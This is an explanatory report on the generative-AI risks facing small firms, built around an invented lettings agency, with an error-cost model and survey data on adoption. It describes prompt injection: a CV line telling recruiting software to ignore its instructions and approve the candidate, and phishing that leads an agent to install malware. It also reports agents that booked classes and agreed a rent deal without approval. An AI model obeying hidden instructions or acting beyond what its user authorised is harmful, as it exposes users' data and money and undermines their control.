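# How small businesses without technical staff manage the risks of generative AI

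## What small businesses use generative AI for and what can go wrong

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or audio from patterns it has learned in existing material. The best-known examples are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. The same program can draft a letter, summarise a lease or answer a tax question, and using it takes no technical skill, which is much of its appeal to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). An SME is usually a business with fewer than 250 employees, though American surveys often set the limit at 500. Firms with 1 to 9 employees are called "micro" businesses, and those with 10 to 49 are called "small".

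Small businesses use generative AI mostly for ordinary office work. In late 2024, more than 8,500 American firms answered an open question about AI in the Federal Reserve's Small Business Credit Survey. Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms (2026), in *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses*, found owners using it for meeting notes, product descriptions, contracts, staff policies and obituaries. Many used a chatbot in place of a search engine, including for questions about law and tax. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the pattern of use seems to have held. When the insurance agency Simply Business surveyed 1,047 American owners for its 2026 outlook, research and brainstorming were the most common uses, followed by writing content.

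### How a small firm gets it

The simplest way for a small business to use generative AI is through a free chatbot in a browser. Paid plans offer higher limits and better models. Software the firm already has may also include AI, sometimes without the firm asking for it. One owner complained to the Federal Reserve's researchers that a bookkeeping program had added AI features that couldn't be switched off. A firm can also rent a chatbot for its website to answer customers when the office is closed.

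The newest form is the AI agent, a system that produces text and also takes actions, such as sending messages or changing files. In May 2026 Anthropic launched a package of this kind for small firms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Small Business*, the owner switches it on, connects QuickBooks, PayPal, email and office software, and picks a job such as chasing invoices or planning payroll.

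Consumer and business plans often differ in how the provider may use customer data. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on what people type into its services for individuals unless they opt out. It does not train on data from its business plans by default. Business plans also let an administrator control users' access, but OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* presents these controls as being for "your IT team", which many small firms do not have.

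Some paid plans are consumer plans, including Anthropic's Pro and Max, so an owner who pays for "Pro" may wrongly believe that the firm has bought the business version.

### One lettings agency, four uses

An invented lettings agency in an English town has six people: the owner, two negotiators who show flats, a property manager, an administrator and a part-time bookkeeper. An outside accountant files the tax return. A local IT supplier set up the email and comes when something breaks.

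AI can cost this agency money in four ways: confidential data leaves the firm, someone accepts a wrong answer, hidden instructions manipulate the tool, or a supplier fails or changes its terms. *Artificial intelligence for small business*, a guide from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, uses three headings because it puts wrong answers and manipulation together. It is better to separate them, because careful reading can catch a wrong date in a letter but not an instruction hidden in white type on a white page.

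Shadow AI is staff use of AI tools that the business has not approved or does not know about. For example, a property manager who has to tell a tenant that the rent is going up might paste the tenant's file into a free chatbot on her own account, without the owner knowing. The file includes the tenant's name, address, payment history, and a note about the hospital stay that explains two late payments. Even if the provider never trained on the file, the tenant's medical history would then be on another company's computers. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a real case on a larger scale. In early 2025, a contractor for an Australian organisation gave an AI system personal details, including health records, about people taking part in a government scheme. This was a notifiable data breach.

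The letter may also be wrong. English tenancy law changed on 1 May 2026. Landlords can no longer evict a tenant without giving a reason, and most private tenancies are now rolling, according to Woking Borough Council's *Renters' Rights Act* page for landlords. Propertymark's *Renters’ Rights Act* advice to letting agents adds that landlords may raise the rent only once every 12 months, and only through a formal document called a section 13 notice. A model trained mostly on older text can easily produce a courteous, well-organised letter that raises the rent under a clause in the tenancy agreement, as agents used to do.

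Current chatbots can look up recent rules, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *AI tools provide inconsistent rental property advice* (Loc, 2026) reports that when the estate agency 1st Avenue compared three major AI platforms, they gave different guidance on costs, tenancy rules and safety checks. An estate agency has an interest in publicising that result. But when two tools contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a property manager who consults only one won't see the contradiction.

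The agency's owner asks an AI tool whether to add VAT when recharging a landlord for a plumber's visit, and gets a clear answer in seconds. The correct treatment depends on details such as who engaged the plumber, but the owner did not know these mattered and left them out of the question. Plausible output that is false or invented is called a hallucination, and the standard example is a court case that does not exist. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, whatever caused the error. A loss occurs only when the output is wrong and someone acts on it.

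Owners in the Federal Reserve's survey disagreed about how good such answers are. One found them "better and easier to understand" than search results, while another warned that the information is "frequently incorrect". Both may be right, since an answer can be easy to understand and still be wrong. In LandlordZONE's *Landlords using AI cause tribunal hearing headaches*, Tessa Shepperson of the legal service Landlord Law describes both landlords and tenants relying on false AI advice, some of which comes to light in court. This is one practitioner's impression, and it covers only errors that somebody caught. Other errors, such as one in a tax return, can go unnoticed for years.

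The agency has a chatbot on its website that answers questions about viewings, deposits and repairs. Many landlords have done something similar. *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters* (Bisaha, 2026) reported on American landlords who use chatbots to deal with tenants, and on a renter who wanted help from a human. Unlike the property manager's letter, which she could read before posting, the chatbot's answers reach customers before anyone at the agency has read them, so a wrong statement about a deposit goes out in the firm's name.

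The website chatbot also ties the agency to suppliers it knows little about. The agency rents it from a software company, which probably rents the language model from another company. A breach at either company could expose what tenants have typed. Either could also withdraw the product or change the model, which would change the answers on the agency's website. Ochman (2026), in *What 1,000 small business owners taught us about AI*, describes a five-person trucking compliance firm in Tennessee whose main software vendor gave it 30 days' notice. Ochman, who works for Anthropic, presents the story as a success because the team rebuilt the system with Claude, but it also shows how exposed a five-person firm is to one vendor's decision.

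Terms can change while the product stays the same. In August 2025, Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans to choose whether it could train on their chats. If they agreed, it would keep new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks such terms, describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Business plans were exempt, but an employee who has a personal account and accepts a pop-up without reading it can change what happens to the agency's data, and the owner would have no way of knowing.

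Finally, the agency connects an agent to its shared inbox, calendar and accounts. An agent can act on its own errors. For example, it can send a bad email itself, while a chatbot's draft has no effect until a person sends it.

Two incidents from 2026 show this in practice. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a news report about an AI assistant that someone had used to book gym classes. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. The other case is closer to the lettings trade. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a North Carolina tenant who owed $4,000 in rent received an email from the leasing office agreeing that she could pay on 30 November. She received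 an eviction notice days later. The landlord's AI assistant had written the email, reportedly by mistake and without the landlord's knowledge. The tenant thought a person had written it, partly because it mentioned the hole in her bathroom ceiling.

Nobody attacked either of those systems, but an agent that reads incoming email also gives strangers a way in through prompt injection. They hide instructions in text that the AI system reads, which make it act against its user's interest. A language model receives the user's request and the email or document it concerns as one run of text, then predicts what should follow. It has no firm internal separation between instructions and the material it is meant to work on. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who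 hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. A would-be tenant could do the same in a reference letter. David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fully fix the weakness.

The harm a hidden line can do depends on what the tool can do. If the agency uses AI only to summarise references, the worst outcome is a flattering summary of a bad tenant. If the tool can also send email and access the accounts, a stranger who takes control of it may obtain landlords' bank details. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies cite an email assistant that can write to any inbox as a typical case of too much access. They also describe how an attacker could put instructions in a phishing email to make an AI agent download malicious software.

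Sellers usually address these risks by having a person approve the AI's work. In Claude for Small Business, the owner approves the work before anything "sends, posts, or pays", according to Anthropic, although the owner may later choose to let a task run from start to finish. Approval guards against errors like the one in the gym example, which anyone can spot. It helps much less with errors like the one in the VAT example, because an owner who could not tell that the answer was wrong in a chat window will not be able to tell on an approval screen either.

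### Who can check the answer

Verification capacity is the knowledge, time, sources and outside help a firm has for checking whether an AI output is right. Knowledge means understanding the subject well enough to notice that something looks wrong. Time means what is left for checking after the day's other work, and checking a letter for longer than it would take to write without AI defeats the purpose. Sources are documents the firm can obtain and compare with the output, such as the statute, the official tax guidance or the signed tenancy agreement. A second chatbot is a poor substitute for these, because if it disagrees with the first, the owner still does not know which to believe. Outside help is anyone the firm can ask, such as an accountant, a solicitor, a trade body or an IT supplier.

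A firm's ability to catch AI mistakes varies from task to task. Ochman mentions a Chicago-area painting contractor, in business since 1984, who noticed that Claude had priced a job from floor area instead of the actual wall measurements. He caught the error because he knows how to price painting work, but that experience would not necessarily help him spot a mistake about payroll tax.

Large firms employ specialists to deal with this. One in-house lawyer can approve a letter template that goes to ten thousand tenants, so the salary adds little to the cost of each letter. The tax department knows to ask who hired the plumber, security staff decide what an agent may open, and a purchasing team reads the supplier's terms. At the six-person agency, the owner does all four jobs and can call the accountant or the IT supplier, who usually charge for their time. The owner will ask the accountant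 a tax question only after doubting the chatbot's answer enough to pay for a second one. Some owners have even less help, including one who said "I don't know how, and there is nobody to teach me" in the Federal Reserve's survey.

Small firms are not necessarily at greater risk than large ones. The agency's owner knows most of the tenants by name and might well stop a letter that a head office would have sent. A large company also has more staff using unapproved tools, more data to lose and more systems for an AI agent to reach.

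Evidence is needed to tell whether firms that cannot check AI output suffer more from its errors. The comparison should use error exposure, which is the expected loss from AI errors that a firm fails to catch before using the output, measured per item or as a share of revenue. Lists of known failures cannot answer the question without a base rate, in this case the share of all firms that are small. If nine in ten firms on such a list were small, small firms would not be overrepresented in a country where nine in ten firms are small.

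The agency's owner has to decide which precautions are worth the trouble. The practical options are lightweight controls, which an owner without technical training can set up and maintain at little cost. Examples include a rule against pasting tenants' names into a chatbot and having a second person read any letter that cites the law. Each control takes some time away from letting flats, so it matters which ones are supported by evidence.

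## A simple model of what unchecked errors cost

A firm's error exposure over a month is the product of four quantities:

N × e × (1 − d) × c

The firm uses N AI outputs, and a share e of them contain a material error, meaning one that would cost money if someone acted on it. The firm catches a share d of those errors in time. The remaining share, 1 − d, gets through, and each of these errors costs c on average.

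In this illustrative example, two lettings agencies each use 200 AI outputs a month. At both, 3% of outputs, or six a month, are wrong, and each uncaught error costs £400. One agency has an experienced manager who catches 80% of the errors, so 1.2 a month get through and cost £480. The other catches 30%, so 4.2 a month get through and cost £1,680.

### How firm size changes each term

A six-person agency normally uses fewer AI outputs than a national chain, but it may use more per employee because its staff have no tax or legal department to ask.

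The error rate, e, depends on the question as well as the tool. Small firms probably ask simpler questions, which lowers e. But an owner who leaves out an important detail, as in the VAT example, will get a worse answer than a tax specialist would get from the same model. Small firms seem most likely to be at a disadvantage on d, at least in law and tax.

Each error usually costs a small firm less, because a wrong letter affects one tenancy, while a wrong template at the chain affects thousands. But the cost doesn't fall in proportion to revenue, because a solicitor charges much the same to sort out one invalid rent increase whether the small firm or the chain sent the letter.

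Suppose the weaker agency takes £30,000 a month. Its £1,680 exposure is then 5.6% of revenue. A chain that takes £20 million, uses 20,000 outputs, catches 80% of errors and loses £1,000 on each one it misses has an exposure of £120,000, or 0.6%. Much of that difference comes from assuming that the agency uses nearly seven outputs per £1,000 of revenue and the chain uses one. If the agency also used one, its exposure would be 0.84% of revenue. So small firms may lose less per error and still lose more relative to their revenue, but how much more depends heavily on how much they use AI.

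### When a check pays

An unchecked output costs e × c on average. If the firm first spends k on a check, it pays k and still loses e × (1 − d) × c. The check therefore saves money when

e × d × c > k

or, solving for the sum at stake, when c is greater than k ÷ (e × d). Suppose a check costs £2, which is about eight minutes of staff time at £15 an hour. With 3% of outputs wrong, checking pays above about £83 for the firm that catches 80% of errors, and above about £222 for the firm that catches 30%.

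A weak checker therefore has a reason to check less. If a letter has £150 at stake and checking it costs £2, the better checker cuts the expected loss from £4.50 to 90p. The weaker checker would cut it only to £3.15, saving £1.35, so it does better to send the letter unchecked. Its expected loss is then five times the better checker's, compared with three and a half times if both had checked.

Outside help raises d, but it also raises k. If an accountant charges £50 to check an answer and catches 95% of errors, the check is worth paying for only when more than about £1,750 is at stake. The VAT treatment of a whole year's repairs could easily involve that much, unlike that of a single plumber's bill.

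False alarms add to the cost of checking. If the weaker checker also flags 5% of the correct outputs, and each false alarm costs £20, each check costs about £3 and the threshold rises from £222 to £330. *Priced, not passed* (2026), a test of AI agents that audit company tax records, prices a missed error at the fine multiplied by the chance of an audit, and a false alarm at the cost of the professional hours spent on it. On that measure, AI agents working alone did no better than a conventional program with fixed rules, but they did better in most conditions when that program ran first.

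The rule assumes that the firm will use the output either way. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), a theoretical paper about readers of AI-assisted research, adds the option of ignoring the output. In its model, checking is better than trusting when the chance of error times the damage exceeds the cost of verifying, which is the same as the rule above with perfect checking. If verifying costs enough, it is never the best choice, and the reader chooses between trusting and ignoring. Suppose AI saves a lettings agency £10 of work on a letter with £400 at stake. After paying for the check and the remaining errors, the better checker gains £5.60. The weaker checker loses 40p and would do better to write the letter without AI.

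Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, let the effort spent on checking vary as well. A worker in their model can do the task by hand, hand it to AI, or hand it to AI and check the result. More effort catches more errors, but each increase in effort helps less and is more burdensome than the last. The worker picks the option with the highest value to them, so a tiny difference in checking skill can lead someone to switch from careful checking to not using AI, or from manual work to AI. Some workers who are poor at checking then produce worse results for their employer than they did before AI, although their choices are rational for them.

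This happens because the worker and the employer want different things. In the model, someone who bears the full gain and loss cannot end up worse off with AI, since they can always refuse to use it. A sole trader is close to that position, but the lettings agency's property manager is not, because she saves the time while the agency bears the loss from any mistake. Huang and colleagues also find that workers who overestimate the AI check its work too little, which could affect a sole trader as much as anyone.

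To show how the model could use data, they took records of a clinician reading chest X-rays. On 38 cases, the clinician was completely right 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% of the time with AI, which cut the reading time by about a third. The AI alone was right on 36.8%. From these figures they inferred that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The difference between working alone and working with AI was only two cases, which proves little, but even a trained professional's d may be far below 80%.

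### Error rates on ordinary business tasks

Published tests measure e for particular kinds of work. They mostly leave out the easiest tasks a small firm gives AI, such as rewording an email, so their error rates are probably higher than the firm's overall rate.

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, answers questions an owner might ask about tax or official rules. It runs on Anthropic's Claude models and draws only on official guidance. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports accuracy of 90%, up from 76% in the earliest benchmark. Assessors marked an answer accurate only if it met the standards of published guidance, and many of the "inaccurate" answers covered only part of the question. The assistant also scored higher on government questions than widely used consumer chatbots. It performed just as well on the more than 15,000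 questions it handled after a soft launch in March, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026).

Tax may be harder than the average topic. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British tax charity, tested the same assistant on common tax questions in May and found lower accuracy, though on a much smaller sample. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes an answer that no capital gains tax would arise when a person gives a house to a sister, but the law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value. Another answer began with a confident "No" and mentioned only later that the person's other income could change the result.

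For complete tax returns, the best evidence comes from the United States. *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, gave nine models 55 invented taxpayers, a library of official guidance and a blank return. The models had to identify missing facts and ask a simulated taxpayer for them, a step missing from the lettings agency's VAT question. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final outcome on 81.8% of returns. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the stricter measure, getting every key field right on 64.0%. A different test, *TaxCalcBench* (2025), supplied all the necessary information, and the best model in July 2025 computed under a third of its simplified returns correctly.

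Scores also depend on what counts as a correct answer. In September 2026, Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) tested 18 models on 193 questions about American corporate tax. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 77.64% with partial credit allowed, but only 49.22% of its answers met every requirement. The questions come from the work of large companies' tax departments, and each answer has to meet about 24 requirements on average, so an incomplete answer often wouldn't cost a small firm anything. On the broader questions in Vals AI's *TaxEval v2* (2026), Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 80.38% and Claude Fable 5 scored 76.94%.

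Bookkeeping tests range from easy to very hard. DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) lists scores of 79.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, 77.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 66.0% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports that the test had 101 tasks, including classifying transactions and reconciling bank accounts. DualEntry has a commercial interest in general chatbots scoring poorly, because it sells accounting software and argues that they need the kind of controls such software provides.

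*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 harder tasks from the month-end close, when a bookkeeper reconciles and finalises the accounts. A typical task required seven or eight files, and the designers planted contradictions in the material. The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the marking criteria. Each model tried every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of tasks completely right on all eight attempts. If an AI tool closes one month correctly, that is therefore weak evidence that it will close the next one correctly. Answers to simple questions can vary too. NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity were inconsistent when staff repeated the same tax question.

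For factual questions, a model that says it doesn't know is much safer than one that guesses, because the owner then knows to look elsewhere. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests recall of difficult facts in business, law and other fields. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, the best result, and about 12% wrongly. So when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer in only 4% of such cases, the lowest rate of any model, which means it answered at most 4% of all the questions wrongly.

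On this evidence, an error rate of 3% is a plausible guess for a mix of easy office work but too low for tax and accounts. At the 10% that GOV.UK Chat's results suggest, the exposures in the worked example rise to £1,600 and £5,600. Checking is then worthwhile when an error would cost more than £25 for the better checker, or £67 for the weaker one. Error rates may be higher than in these tests for owners who use free chatbots, which often run on weaker models.

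### Whether better models close the gap

If a new model cuts the error rate in the worked example from 3% to 1%, the minimum amount at stake that justifies a check triples, to £250 for the better checker and £667 for the weaker one. With £400 at stake, checking is still worthwhile for the better checker but no longer for the weaker one.

| Situation, with £400 lost per uncaught error | Better checker | Weaker checker |
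|---|---|---|
| 3% wrong, 200 outputs, both check | £480 | £1,680 |
| 1% wrong, 200 outputs, both check | £160 | £560 |
| 1% wrong, 200 outputs, weaker checker stops | £160 | £800 |
| 1% wrong, 600 outputs, weaker checker stops | £480 | £2,400 |

For the same amount of work, the better model helps both firms, even if the weaker one stops checking. The gap between them shrinks from £1,200 to £640, although the ratio rises from 3.5 to 5. A firm that catches nothing benefits in direct proportion to the fall in e, which is a strong argument that better models help the firms that are worst at checking.

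The last row shows how growth in use can undo the gain. If the firm triples its use of AI, the weaker checker's exposure ends up higher than it was with the worse model. A firm might well do this, since people tend to give more work to a tool that makes fewer mistakes, including work where mistakes cost more. The firm isn't necessarily worse off, because it also gets three times as much work out of the tool. But it has more to lose if the error rate turns out to be higher than the owner thinks.

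Rarer errors may also be harder to notice. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps a reader judge if its answer is right. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to give the least helpful explanations, and the difference came mainly from their wrong answers. Most of the readers were AI models, but 19 students also took part, and they judged maths answers correctly 83.6% of the time without an explanation and 80.9% with one. The answers came from models such as Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3, which are now well behind the best, so the study needs repeating with current models.

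Stronger AI agents also make different kinds of errors. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) examined why AI agents get financial spreadsheets wrong. Among the Claude and GPT agents, 85% of faulty attempts came from misreading or poor professional judgment, and 13% from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For the weaker agents from other developers, the figures were 52% and 47%. An owner can see that a spreadsheet won't open or that a total is missing, but needs to know some accounting to notice that the AI has treated a deposit as income.

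A quick check is less informative when the output is longer. If a document contains ten facts and one is wrong, a reader who checks three at random has a 30% chance of finding the error. With one wrong fact among sixty, the chance falls to 5%. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) presents a more general model, in which passing a check is weaker evidence about the whole document as the document grows, and is especially fragile evidence when errors are sparse.

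Even so, d would have to fall a long way to cancel a large improvement in e. When the error rate drops from 3% to 1%, the better checker is worse off only if its catch rate drops from 80% to below 40%. The weaker checker is better off even if its catch rate drops to zero. For a fixed set of tasks, better models should therefore reduce losses at most firms.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work falls much faster than the cost of verifying it, because verification needs scarce expertise and feedback can be slow. For some tasks, checking stops being worth the money even though it is still possible. Small firms already face a version of this when a chatbot answers a tax question for pennies but an accountant charges the same as last year to check the answer.

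### Where the model fails

The formula uses averages, so it hides linked errors. If an AI tool has the wrong rule about rent increases, it may put that rule into every rent increase letter the agency sends. One good check would then fix all of them, but if the error is missed, the agency could send forty invalid notices. Asking other people, such as landlords on a forum, may not help if they used the same tool. Similarly, *AI-Augmented Research* shows that once enough papers simply repeat an AI's answer, a summary of the literature is right only when the AI is right.

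A single average cost also hides rare disasters. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) criticises tests that mark each answer right or wrong, because an AI agent that deletes a company's live database does far more damage than one that misspells a command. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 uncaught errors cost £200 each and the other costs £200,000. The average is about £400. An agency that misses 4.2 errors a month would meet the £200,000 error about once in 20 years, and until then its owner would reasonably think mistakes cost £200. A chain could absorb the loss, but a six-person firm might have to close. When an AI agent can do something that can't be undone, the owner should consider the worst outcome as well as the average.

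The formula also includes the errors AI makes but not the ones it prevents. People make VAT mistakes without AI too. In the model that Huang and colleagues use, unchecked AI lowers the chance of a correct result only when the AI is less reliable than the person it replaces. An owner who would otherwise have guessed may do better with an answer that is right 90% of the time, even if they can't check it.

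Owners can't work out their exposure from the mistakes they find. A firm that catches two errors a month might be catching 80% of 2.5 errors or 30% of nearly seven. Errors that nobody discovers cost money without leaving a trace in the firm's records. To estimate e and d, someone who knows the subject would have to recheck a sample of outputs the firm had already accepted.

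## What independent surveys say about use and precautions

A firm's exposure to AI errors depends first on how much it uses AI. Survey estimates of the share of American firms using it at all in late 2025 and early 2026 range from 18% to 78%, mostly because researchers counted different things and asked different people.

### Why adoption figures range so widely

The 18% comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys American firms every two weeks, using a sample with a mix of firm sizes similar to the country's. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares this figure with results from two other surveys from around the same time. In one, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work. In the other, a survey of senior managers, the figure was 78%, but that is the share of the labour force employed at firms that use AI.

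*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when each firm counts in proportion to its employment. Both rates come from the same survey answers, but large firms count for more in the second. For example, if nine firms have 5 employees each, a tenth has 455, and only the tenth uses AI, then 10% of firms use it but 91% of employees work at a firm that does. By Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms and provide 27% of the jobs.

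Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and by the end about 10% said yes, according to TechInformed. When the bureau asked instead about "any of its business functions", 18% said yes. The rate among manufacturers more than doubled, presumably because a factory that used a chatbot only to draft emails would have answered no to the earlier question.

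The regional Federal Reserve Banks define AI use more loosely in their Small Business Credit Survey. A Cleveland Fed speaker (2026) explained that this definition covers any use for work by the business or its employees, including AI features in software the firm already has. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026) found that 46% of American employers with fewer than 500 staff used AI in this sense in autumn 2025. The lettings agency would count as a user if just one negotiator had asked ChatGPT to describe a flat.

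The answer also depends on who completes the survey. About one in ten Census respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. An owner who doesn't know about an employee's free AI account would answer "no", so shadow AI lowers the count. Senior managers may overstate use because, as Allen points out, they can feel pressure to present AI as an efficiency measure.

Survey results also depend on how researchers find the firms. The Federal Reserve Banks use a convenience sample, made up of firms they can reach, and weight the answers to resemble the national mix. About a fifth of respondents skipped the AI questions, which were optional and came at the end. Owners with no interest in AI may have been the most likely to skip them. Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026) reports that 76% of small businesses use AI, although only 14% have fully integrated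 it into their core operations.

Payment records avoid some of these problems. JPMorganChase tracked small businesses' payments to AI services. In its 2025 cohort, 10% of firms were paying within six months, a level the 2019 cohort took more than six years to reach. But payment records omit the use of free chatbots and can't show whether a bookkeeping subscription now includes AI.

### Two OECD surveys and the official count

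The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has published two surveys of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) whose results could be mistaken for a trend. For the first, Lane and Ruggiu's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce*, the polling company Ipsos interviewed whoever had the best overview of technology at each of more than 5,000 SMEs in late 2024. The firms were in Austria, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Korea and the United Kingdom, and the sample was representative in each country. Overall, 31% of the firms used generative AI, ranging from 24% in Japan to 39% in Germany.

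The second survey ran from late 2025 to early 2026, and 61% of its respondents used AI. Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin (2026), in *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*, warn that the sample is not representative. Companies such as Amazon, Rakuten and Kakao distributed the questionnaire to businesses on their platforms, so every respondent already had some experience with digital tools. Retailers made up 42% of the sample, about twice their usual share of SMEs.

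Of the 2,018 responses, 1,376 came from Japan and only 23 from the United States. The paper's averages generally weight the twelve countries equally, so one American answer counts as much as about 60 Japanese ones. Nine countries had fewer than 60 respondents each. Together they supplied 336 answers, a sixth of the sample, but they carry three quarters of the weight in any average that treats countries equally.

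The 61% may be an unweighted share of respondents, since the paper classifies 1,240 of 2,018 as AI users, which is also 61%. If so, Japan dominates the figure, because about three quarters of those users were Japanese. Roughly two thirds of the Japanese respondents would then have used AI, compared with 24% in the representative survey, where Japan came last. A year of growth accounts for part of the difference, as does the broader question, which covered all AI rather than only generative AI. But much of it must come from surveying firms that already sell online.

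Official statistics for 2025 are far lower. Bianchini and colleagues cite an OECD database showing that 17% of small firms and 30% of medium-sized firms used AI. Neither figure covers micro businesses such as the six-person lettings agency.

In the same database, the share of small firms using AI rose from 7% in 2023 to 17.5% in 2025, while the share of large firms rose from 30.4% to 52.1%, according to the International Council for Small Business's *SME AI adoption gap widens*. The gap grew from 23 to 35 percentage points, but large firms went from being more than four times as likely as small ones to use AI to three times as likely.

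The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) has the newest American figures by firm size, which run to early May. Overall, 19.8% of firms were using AI by then. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and under 20% among those with four or fewer. Use had grown since December at firms with 20 or more employees but had not changed significantly at smaller ones. IfM Bonn, a research institute for small and medium-sized firms, reports that about one in five SMEs and nearly one in two large companies in Germany use AI.

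Even among the smallest firms, those with employees are more likely to use AI. AEO's *The Main Street AI Paradox* covers American businesses with fewer than ten staff. Use among those with employees rose from 9.5% to 20% in a year, but only 8.4% of people working alone used AI. The gap between small and large firms may be narrower for chatbots than for AI in general. In the survey of senior managers that Allen cites, use of language models was similar at firms of every size except the largest.

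The Federation of Small Businesses (FSB), a membership body that lobbies for small firms, found that 55% of small British businesses were using AI, up from 20% in 2023 (Clark, 2026, *Trust gap threatens small business AI opportunities, FSB warns*).

| Source | Period | What it counts | Using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, first survey | Late 2024 | Generative AI at SMEs in seven countries | 31% |
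| OECD database, in Bianchini and colleagues | 2025 | AI at small and medium-sized firms | 17% and 30% |
| Federal Reserve Banks | Autumn 2025 | Any work use at American employers with under 500 staff | 46% |
| FSB, in Clark | November 2025 | AI at British small businesses | 55% |
| Bianchini and colleagues, own survey | Winter 2025–26 | AI at SMEs on digital platforms | 61% |
| Goldman Sachs | Published March 2026 | AI at small businesses | 76% |
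| U.S. Census Bureau | To May 2026 | AI in any business function, firms of all sizes | 19.8% |

Broad definitions of AI use are useful for studying errors, because a single question to a chatbot can produce a wrong VAT return, but they exaggerate how much firms depend on AI. In the Federal Reserve Banks' survey, 49% of the firms using AI were only experimenting with it and 7% had fully integrated it. Bianchini and colleagues classify 76% of their AI users as "novices", meaning they use standard tools for isolated tasks. Such a firm has few AI outputs a month, so it may face little risk even if it catches almost none of the errors.

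### What firms do to protect themselves

In the 2024 OECD survey, a third or fewer of the SMEs using generative AI were training staff, setting internal guidelines or researching the legal issues. Only 2% of SMEs prohibited the tools. Among non-users, 54% gave copyright, legal or regulatory worries as a barrier, and 52% worried about what would happen to the information they would type in.

The figures for training and guidelines are low partly because of firm size. Someone who works alone has no use for a staff policy, and an owner with two employees can simply tell them not to paste customers' details into ChatGPT. A firm of 200 can't rely on telling each person informally. The overall figure combines firms of all these sizes, so it doesn't show how many firms that need a policy lack one. Having a policy also doesn't prove that staff follow it.

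Bianchini and colleagues report a more encouraging figure, with 70% of the AI users in their survey having an "AI strategy", but their definition was broad. The survey asked firms how they were integrating AI and counted every answer except "no strategy". A third described a top-down process, 19% relied on platforms and 14% worked from the bottom up. A shop that only uses the AI features in its sales platform could fall within the 70%, even if it has no written rules and nobody reads the output.

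In answer to the survey's more specific questions about digital security, 60% of firms said they used secure passwords and 57% said they used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Only 13% regularly reviewed which information their staff could open, 12% gave formal security training, and 7% had an outside expert assess their security every year. Altogether, 46% had minimal measures or none.

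The access reviews matter most for AI agents. If the lettings agency's administrator can still open the landlords' bank details because of a job she did three years ago, an agent connected through her account may be able to open them too. Fewer than 13% of SMEs may well carry out such reviews, since this sample leans towards firms that are comfortable with technology. The firms with the weakest security may also have less to protect, though. Among the Japanese respondents, those with stronger security measures tended to use more digital tools.

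IfM Bonn found that the share of German companies offering training in information and communication technology fell among SMEs between 2022 and 2024 but rose among large enterprises, to 78%. These figures cover general computer training, not training in how to check a chatbot's answers, but a firm that has stopped offering the first is unlikely to have started offering the second. Better American figures may follow, because in November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking firms about AI-related training and changes to how they work. Software companies also publish surveys on AI policies, though they often sell products meant to fix the problems they report.

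### Whether AI is replacing the people who would catch its errors

Small firms can use outside help to check AI output, but some are buying less of it. In the 2024 OECD survey, 14% of SMEs using generative AI said it had reduced their reliance on external contractors. The OECD suggests that these firms may now do work in-house that they used to send out. In the Federal Reserve Banks' survey a year later, 18% of AI users said AI had lowered their spending on outside services, 11% said it had raised it, and 71% saw no change.

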